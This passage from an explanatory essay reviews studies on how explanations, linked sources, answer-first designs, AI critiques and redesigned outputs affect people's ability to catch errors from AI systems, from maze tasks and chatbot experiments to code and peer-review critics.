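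In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the drawn route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. Solving a small maze takes hardly more effort than following a drawn route through it. In a large maze, following the route saves a long search, so more people check.

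A second experiment replaced the drawn route with written directions ("left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong answers than they did with the drawing, and in an exploratory comparison the directions were no better than no explanation at all. Like the drawing, the directions described a route to the exit, but participants had to trace it square by square to use it, and many probably didn't. Overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests that some people had been skipping the check rather than trying it and failing.

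The maze task suits explanations because every wrong answer had a visible fault. In one small exploratory version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw it accepted no wrong answers. But a program that can detect where a route becomes impossible could have rejected the answer itself. Errors in an analyst's notes on a delivery script are not visible in this way, so the manager still has to check whether the analyst's reasons are true.

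In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalise the maze result into the rule that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. If a machine gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader doesn't need to read further. But if it labels a film review favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

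Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and checked whether people working with a machine did better than either did alone. The combination did better in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the explanations may have added nothing, since people did as well with only the machine's answers and its stated confidence. Such a perfect match deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how each study had turned out. Two of the five successes also involved explanations that people could question interactively, which may have helped for other reasons.

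A small change to a question can also make the same explanation useless. Suppose someone wants to know which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect a drawn route to one exit to help very little, because it shows nothing about the other two. They expect the shortest routes to all three to help. The person could compare their lengths, though she would have to trust that each was the shortest way to its exit.

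Even perfect checking adds little accuracy when the machine is usually wrong. In another of their examples, a person who can classify 80% of images correctly works with a system that gets 10% right. She can always tell when the system is right, so she accepts its correct answers and classifies the rest herself. This raises her accuracy only to 82% (10% + 0.8 × 90%).

### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

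A chatbot's explanation is usually a paragraph of supporting facts, which is harder to test than a line on a maze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they looked at a source and noticed the mistake.

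The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, having published their design and analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three working links, or with both.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Minutes taken when Theta was wrong |
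|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources improved their checking, making them agree more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong. The overall gain was modest. Participants got about 53% of the questions right with sources alone and about 45% with neither, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the low scores are weak evidence of how people do on ordinary questions.

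Theta's accuracy also affects which kind of help looks best. If people kept agreeing at the rates in the table but Theta were right 90% of the time, they would score about 72% with explanations and 69% with sources. Explanations would do better because agreeing would usually be right, even though they made people less likely to catch an error. Someone who always agreed with Theta would score 90%. If a trial reports only overall accuracy, readers can therefore mistake more trust for better checking.

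The sources did not make the job quicker. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people with links took about half a minute longer than people without them, probably because some used the links for a check they would otherwise have skipped. Making each check easier can therefore increase the total time spent checking.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Even 37% is poor for people with real and mostly accurate sources in front of them.

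Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, people usually accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction, much as many of Glenberg's students missed contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

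### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach is to make people think about the question before the machine's answer can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system made suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

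Some of the 199 participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the last three designs together and found no significant differences among them, so the results can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
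|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but these people still did far worse than those who had never seen a suggestion. Across all the meals, the gain disappeared. Judging from the averages, success when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing that people rejected more of the good suggestions along with the bad ones. Making people stop and think seems to have made them rely less on the AI without making them much better at telling when it was right.

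Participants rated the three designs as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted the three designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by asking its users might pick a less safe one.

Answering first took little effort in this experiment because participants only had to choose from two short lists. For the delivery script, the manager would have to write a script herself, which would take all the effort she hoped to save by delegating. She could instead spend a few minutes making only the six choices before she reads the analyst's version.

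Scientific reviewing is closer to that case, because a reviewer can judge a paper without redoing the study. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a randomised pilot with 50 students. Each will submit a review they cannot change afterwards, then either receive AI feedback or keep working alone for the same time. The researchers plan to count the major problems the students find, the false ones they raise and the good judgments they abandon. Giving both groups equal time matters because any improvement after feedback might otherwise come only from taking a second look.

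### Critiques that point to possible faults

A critique shows the checker where something may be wrong, but not why the producer made a choice. For example, a program that should open only files in the folder "/safedir" might test whether a file's path begins with "/safedir". A reviewer could read that line several times and approve it. Once a critique mentions folders with similar names, she can see that files in "/safedir2" would also pass the test.

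*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that was trained at OpenAI to criticise code. The researchers paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors and the model look for them. The model caught substantially more, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

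The model also reported bugs that did not exist, more often in longer critiques. Contractors who started from its critique contributed mostly by filtering it. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added any. Together, a contractor and the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports.

Filtering out a critic's false alarms can take a long time, because ruling out an imagined fault usually takes more work than confirming a real one. Suppose a critique has eight comments, five of them right. If the reviewer needs two minutes to confirm each real fault and ten to rule out each false one, she spends 10 minutes on the real faults and 30 on the false alarms. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer needs to know how many false alarms a critic raises as well as how many bugs it catches.

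Extra material can slow checkers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI system turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. They felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's, and the AI's code gave them no reason to accept their colleague's. When Meta showed the suggestions in full only to the author of the change, the slowdown disappeared.

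Critiques may also do little to help a reviewer understand the work. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automated review were no more confident in their own reviews than those who started without one, even when the automated review found several serious problems. The researchers suggest that the automated review showed reviewers where to look but didn't help them understand the code. Confidence is a poor measure of a review's quality, but their explanation is what one would expect if the reconstruction argument is right.

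Newer models have made critiques of scientific papers much stronger. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A system that reads only the paper has little to alert it that something is missing. A human checker has the same problem when an analyst never thought about duplicates. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many a reader of the pooled critiques would have to sort through.

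For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also repeated one another much more than human reviews did, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second person. The same article describes another test, which found no statistically significant evidence that changes damaging a paper's soundness affected automated reviews more than superficial edits did.

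These studies test the critics rather than the people who use them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors focus on. If so, a critique could narrow their search and lead them to overlook omissions that the AI also missed.

### Designing work so that it is easier to check

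Some product designers try to remove the problem before the checker sees the work. In *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, the consultant Husain (2026) describes three products he advised on. His redesigns are sketches, and he reports no measurements of whether they helped.

The first product answers business questions. If it reports only that net revenue was $4.21 million, a manager has to redo the analysis to check that figure. In Husain's version, it also gives its definition of net revenue, breaks the total down by region and links to an earlier analysis that a colleague had approved. It lists what remains unconfirmed, such as a $0.7 million figure for returned goods that was an estimate because the data had not yet loaded. The definition and the estimate are choice points that the manager no longer has to discover.

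The second product writes lesson plans for physical education teachers. Husain suggests starting from a plan that other schools already use and marking each change, such as cutting four activity stations to three because the teacher has only six balls. The teacher then has to judge only the changes instead of a whole plan. This saves work only if the original plan is trustworthy, and other schools' use of it is weaker evidence of that than the teacher's own check.

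The third turns a patient's records into an expert report of fifty pages or more. A doctor who has to vouch for the report may need as long to check it as to write it. Husain advised showing the doctor the evidence first, with a link to the page behind each fact. The evidence might show, for example, that two doctors recorded opposite results for the same leg test. The reviewing doctor settles such questions, and the software then assembles the report from what he has approved. Because he makes the important choices himself, he has fewer to reconstruct when he checks the report.

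Husain recommends hiding most of the detail until someone asks for it. Meta's experience supports this, since reviewers slowed down when they saw more detail. But most of Kim's participants never opened a link, so a manager may never open the hidden notes either. The estimate for returned goods belongs beside the total, where she will see it without clicking.

### How well the reconstruction argument predicts the results

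The maze experiments fit the argument's claim about effort, since people caught more errors when the explanation saved them a long search. They fit its claim about reasons less well, because a drawn route proves that an exit can be reached whether or not the system found the exit that way. As Fok and Weld also argue, someone judging a single answer can use any reason she can test, not only the producer's.

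People accepted more wrong answers when they received Theta's explanations, which seems to count clearly against the argument. A defender could fairly reply that these were not the producer's reasons, because Kim and colleagues had given ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked it why that answer was correct. But participants had no way to tell a record of real choices from a justification made up afterwards, and a manager reading an analyst's notes may not be able to either.

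The critiques are the hardest result to explain in terms of reconstructing the writer's reasoning. McAleese's contractors found more bugs with the model's help, even though nobody told them why ChatGPT had written the code as it did. Other contractors had inserted many of the bugs on purpose, so those bugs had no honest reasoning behind them to reconstruct. The reviewers' main difficulty with such bugs was knowing where to look.
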